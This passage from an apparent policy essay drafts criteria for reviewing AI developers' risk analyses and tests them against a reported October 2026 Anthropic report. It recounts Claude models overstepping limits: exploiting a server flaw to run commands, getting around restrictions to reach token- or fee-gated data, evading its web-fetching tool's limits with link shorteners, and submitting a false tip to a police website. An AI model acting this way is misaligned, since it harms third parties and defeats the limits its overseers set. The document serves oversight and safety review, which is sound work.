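5. Replay known incidents, including other companies' incidents, against the safeguards that the analysis relies on.
6. Record unanswered questions and any disagreement between reviewers.

A reviewer could spend less time on a system that closely resembles one already reviewed, but would have to record what the review left out and why.

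### Draft departures and finding

A developer may depart from a criterion if it identifies the difference and shows that its alternative meets the general requirement. For example, it might replace the 59 attempts with a smaller experiment that measures how much the AI system helps people of known skill. The draft allows no departure from the duties to disclose every round of tests and to report incidents, because a reviewer could not judge the rest of the analysis without this information.

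If the reviewer accepts the analysis, the finding would read:

> For the named version of the system, the developer has covered the required actors and settings, and its methods support its conclusions within the stated uncertainty. Each departure from the criteria meets the general requirement. This finding holds only while the listed safeguards are active in the listed settings. The attached questions remain open. The finding does not establish that the remaining risk is acceptable. It expires after twelve months or when a reopening condition occurs.

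METR's doubts about Anthropic's method would have ruled out this finding in October, but METR could still have published its opinion separately.

### Testing the draft on Anthropic's October 2026 report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, groups unintended actions by its Claude models into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal impact and were much less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents.

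In one case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given.

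If a developer had submitted a threat model that covered only misuse by outsiders, a reviewer using the draft would have noticed the gap, because the required list includes the AI system itself, along with testing and internal use. But such a list is easy to write after the event, so a fairer test is whether a reviewer could have written it from documents available before July.

Every attacker in the nine attacks modelled by Murray and colleagues is a person or an organisation, so those attacks alone would not have been enough. Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report would have added AI systems, because it covered harm caused largely by a model's own actions. It left out threats that centrally involve people deliberately causing harm. A reviewer who knew both documents would have had good reason to put both people and AI systems on the list.

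The developer might then have replied that another document covered the AI system's own actions. Under the draft, the reviewer would then have had to read that document. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) is a realistic example. Its overview defines the threat as a model that uses its access within an organisation to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions. A police website falls outside this definition because it belongs to someone else. Two analyses with these scopes could each be sound and still omit the case of a model that harms a third party while doing an ordinary task. A careful reviewer could have asked about this in April, but the draft does not guarantee that the reviewer would have noticed the gap.

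The condition for reopening the analysis would have given the reviewer another chance. Anthropic disclosed three of its cybersecurity incidents on 30 July, so under the draft criteria it would have had until 29 August to revise an analysis that covered only outsiders. That deadline would have come before the October report but too late for the Philadelphia case.

The draft covers only about half of what the October report describes. Running commands on somebody else's server and reaching restricted data both count as unauthorised access. The false police tip was sent through a form open to anyone and did not damage the website. The link-shortening services let Claude get around a limit in its own tool, which doesn't necessarily involve breaking into anything. A reviewer could accept a developer's argument that neither the false tip nor the use of link shorteners belongs in a threat model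 of cyberattack. Widening the draft to cover every unauthorised action that affects an outsider would include the false tip, but also many mistakes that have little to do with computer security. A separate threat model for unintended actions would probably work better.

The draft's general requirement also covers only serious harm, and a single false tip that ends up in a spam folder is not serious. But the draft has no criterion for the total harm from many such actions. If an AI system took one such action in every million tasks and people gave it 50 million tasks a day, it would do so 50 times a day.

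Minor events can also be warnings. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant similar in design to Three Mile Island, and operators cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power and its core was not damaged. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake at nearly full power. This is why the draft requires the analysis to be reopened after any unauthorised effect on an outside system, however small. Read strictly, though, even that condition might not cover filling in a form that is open to anyone.

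A reopening condition works only if somebody notices the event. One of the four incidents that Anthropic described in September happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set in which the model had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe as the four. A search aimed at serious break-ins could easily miss a false tip.

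The Philadelphia police had the tip in their records but no reason to look for it. Fortune reported that they learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after Claude submitted it. A reviewer who checked only public reports and complaints would have found nothing. To apply the draft's last criterion, the reviewer would need access to the developer's transcripts and have to search them for minor events as well as attacks.
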